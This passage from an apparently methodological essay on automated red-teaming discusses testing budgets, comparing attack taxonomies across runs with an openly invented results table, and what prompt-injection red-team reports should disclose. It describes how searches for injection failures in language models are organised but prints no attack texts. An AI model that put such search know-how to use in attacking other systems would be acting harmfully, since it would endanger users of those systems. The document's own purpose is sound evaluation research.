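For a rate of 5%, the budget is just enough for 14 risk categories, each split into six styles, for a total of 84 cells. For a rate of 1%, it is enough for the 14 risk categories but no finer division. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so near-copies of one prompt count for less.

The large grid can still be useful if we read it by axis instead of by cell. Each of the ten languages gets 500 attempts, and each risk category gets about 357. Each pair of language and risk category gets about 36, enough for an 84% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. Comparing failure rates takes more attempts. We need about 430 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. The 5,000 attempts are enough for that comparison between two languages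 overall, but not within a single risk category.

Combining techniques uses up a budget even faster. *AutoPI* has 132 sub-techniques, which make 8,646 possible pairs and 374,660 possible sets of three. It tests the sub-techniques one at a time and suggests limiting larger combinations to the most promising ones.

### Testing one partition against another

All these checks can go well and the categories may still steer the search away from important failures. A cross-partition test looks for that directly:

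1. Choose two reasonable partitions, A and B.
2. Run searches under each with the same attacker, target and number of attempts. Use a judge that counts any harm, so that neither partition's labels affect what counts as a success.
3. Repeat the searches several times under each partition, starting from scratch.
4. Pool all the successful attacks, including those an archive would discard, and hide which search found them.
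5. Have people or a model label the pool using a third partition that neither search used.
6. Report which kinds of failure each partition missed, and in how many runs.

Suppose partition A uses attack style and persuasion technique, partition B uses language and the user's claimed situation, and the third uses the type of harm in the response. Here are made-up results from five runs under each.

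| Harm in the response | Runs under A that found it | Runs under B that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5 | 5 |
| Leaked private data | 4 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 5 | 1 |
| False medical claims | 0 | 4 |
| Hateful content | 1 | 0 |
| Illegal drugs | 2 | 3 |

Four runs with B found false medical claims, and no runs with A did. If the partition made no difference, all four would fall under B about 2.4% of the time, so the gap probably isn't luck, though we should allow for having checked six harms. Runs with B never found hateful content, but runs with A found it only once, so that gap is no evidence against B.

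The drugs row shows why one run under each partition isn't enough. Two runs out of five under one partition against three out of five under the other is no sign of a real difference, yet one run picked at random from each would disagree about drugs 52% of the time.

An overall check measures whether runs under the same partition resemble each other more than runs under different partitions, then compares the result with those from every possible regrouping of the runs. With two partitions and three runs each, there are only ten ways to split the runs into equal groups, so the p-value can't go below 10%. Four runs per partition allow 35 groupings, and five allow 126.

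The same table can help a team decide which partition to use for its next run. On average, two runs under A find 4.1 of the six harms, two under B find 4.3, and one under each finds about 4.8. With the same number of runs, switching partitions would find more kinds of failure than repeating either one.

The third partition can also bias the result. If it resembles A, it will probably favour A, because a search that has to fill a category tends to find failures there. It would help to label the pool in two unrelated ways and see whether the conclusion holds.

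None of the red-teaming studies discussed so far reports a full test of this kind. Feffer and colleagues didn't compare kinds of failure, and the attackers in *AutoPI* differed in much more than their categories. The closest examples are from Jónsson and colleagues, who compared hand-made and learned descriptors for sounds, and Grillotti and Cully, who did the same for robots.

A first test needn't take much compute. AutoPI reads its taxonomy from a file, so researchers could replace the taxonomy without changing the search. The new taxonomy would have to describe how the text is built, because the benchmark already fixes the attacker's goal. One pass through the 132 sub-techniques on AgentDojo, without reworking the failures, took about 29 GPU-hours. Five such passes with each of two taxonomies of similar length would take about 290 GPU-hours.

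### Fixed and open taxonomies

*AutoPI* argues for a fixed, shared taxonomy because attackers cannot be compared when each research group measures variety over its own set of strategies. The paper also argues that technique coverage is harder to inflate than embedding distance, which attackers have raised by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant prefixes. These edits do not change the technique, so they do not increase coverage. Chang and colleagues want a common vocabulary so that a company can match the attacks it faces to those a defence was tested against.

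Jónsson and colleagues argue for descriptors that change. They say that a fixed space can fill up, leaving little to drive the search further, and that categories chosen by experts can confine it to what is already familiar. They distinguish matching, where people know what they want and expert features help, from discovery, where those features may be a hindrance. A developer who checks whether an old weakness has returned is doing something like matching, while looking for unknown weaknesses is closer to discovery. Some AI companies also emphasise novelty. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind rewards its automated red-teamer for finding new manipulation techniques, but hasn't published a list of strategies or any coverage figures.

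Damianakis and Psounis offer some evidence that their fixed list is broad. They compared it with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. However, they made the comparison themselves and set aside 709 of the categories because these concerned something other than construction, such as delivery or goal. The result supports their list as a classification of how people build known injections. It can't show that construction is the right way to divide attacks for a particular decision, or that nobody will invent a new kind of attack.

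In practice the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Damianakis and Psounis call PIAtlas a living taxonomy, and Chang and colleagues name properties they might add, such as whether an injection arrives as text, image or audio. The remaining problem is how to update a list and still be able to compare new results with old ones. If a later version of the taxonomy added six techniques that AutoPI had never tried, AutoPI's coverage would fall from 31 of 34 techniques (91%) to 31 of 40 (78%). Researchers can solve most of this problem by numbering the versions and storing the attack texts, so that they can relabel old attacks and report results under both versions.

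A team can also split its attempts, for instance by using 4,000 of 5,000 on a fixed list and 1,000 on a search without one. The team can compare the fixed-list results with those from last year's model, and the search may find attacks to add to the list next year. No experiment yet supports a particular split.

### What a report should disclose

Feffer and colleagues go as far as calling an attack success rate uninterpretable without the instructions behind it. Some researchers, including Samvelyan and colleagues, withhold their instructions to prevent misuse. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing withheld instructions along their thirteen dimensions, which would at least tell readers how specific the instructions were and whether they defined harm. The other papers ask for details about the categories and results. Combined with the problems above, their requests suggest that a report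 should include:

- **The purpose and the instructions.** Readers need to know which decision the categories were meant to serve.
- **The categories.** This means the version, the definitions and the rules for borderline cases, with a note of what the team left out on purpose and which cells were impossible.
- **The source of each label.** The team may have assigned it before writing the attack or read it off the result, and it may describe the intended harm or the actual one.
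- **Agreement between raters on each axis, and how many attacks have no label.** In *AutoPI*, a provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls. The resulting gaps removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the main coverage comparison, but at most three from any other run, so they may have cost those two rivals some coverage.
- **Attempts and successes in each category.** A single coverage percentage hides both. If the full table is too large, totals for each axis are still useful.
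- **The order of the search and when it stopped.** AutoPI stops at the first success in each scenario and tries most disguised text near the end, so it gives those techniques fewer chances to succeed.
- **The attacks that fitted nowhere.** A count and a general description are enough if the texts are dangerous.
- **The number of independent runs and how much they differed.**
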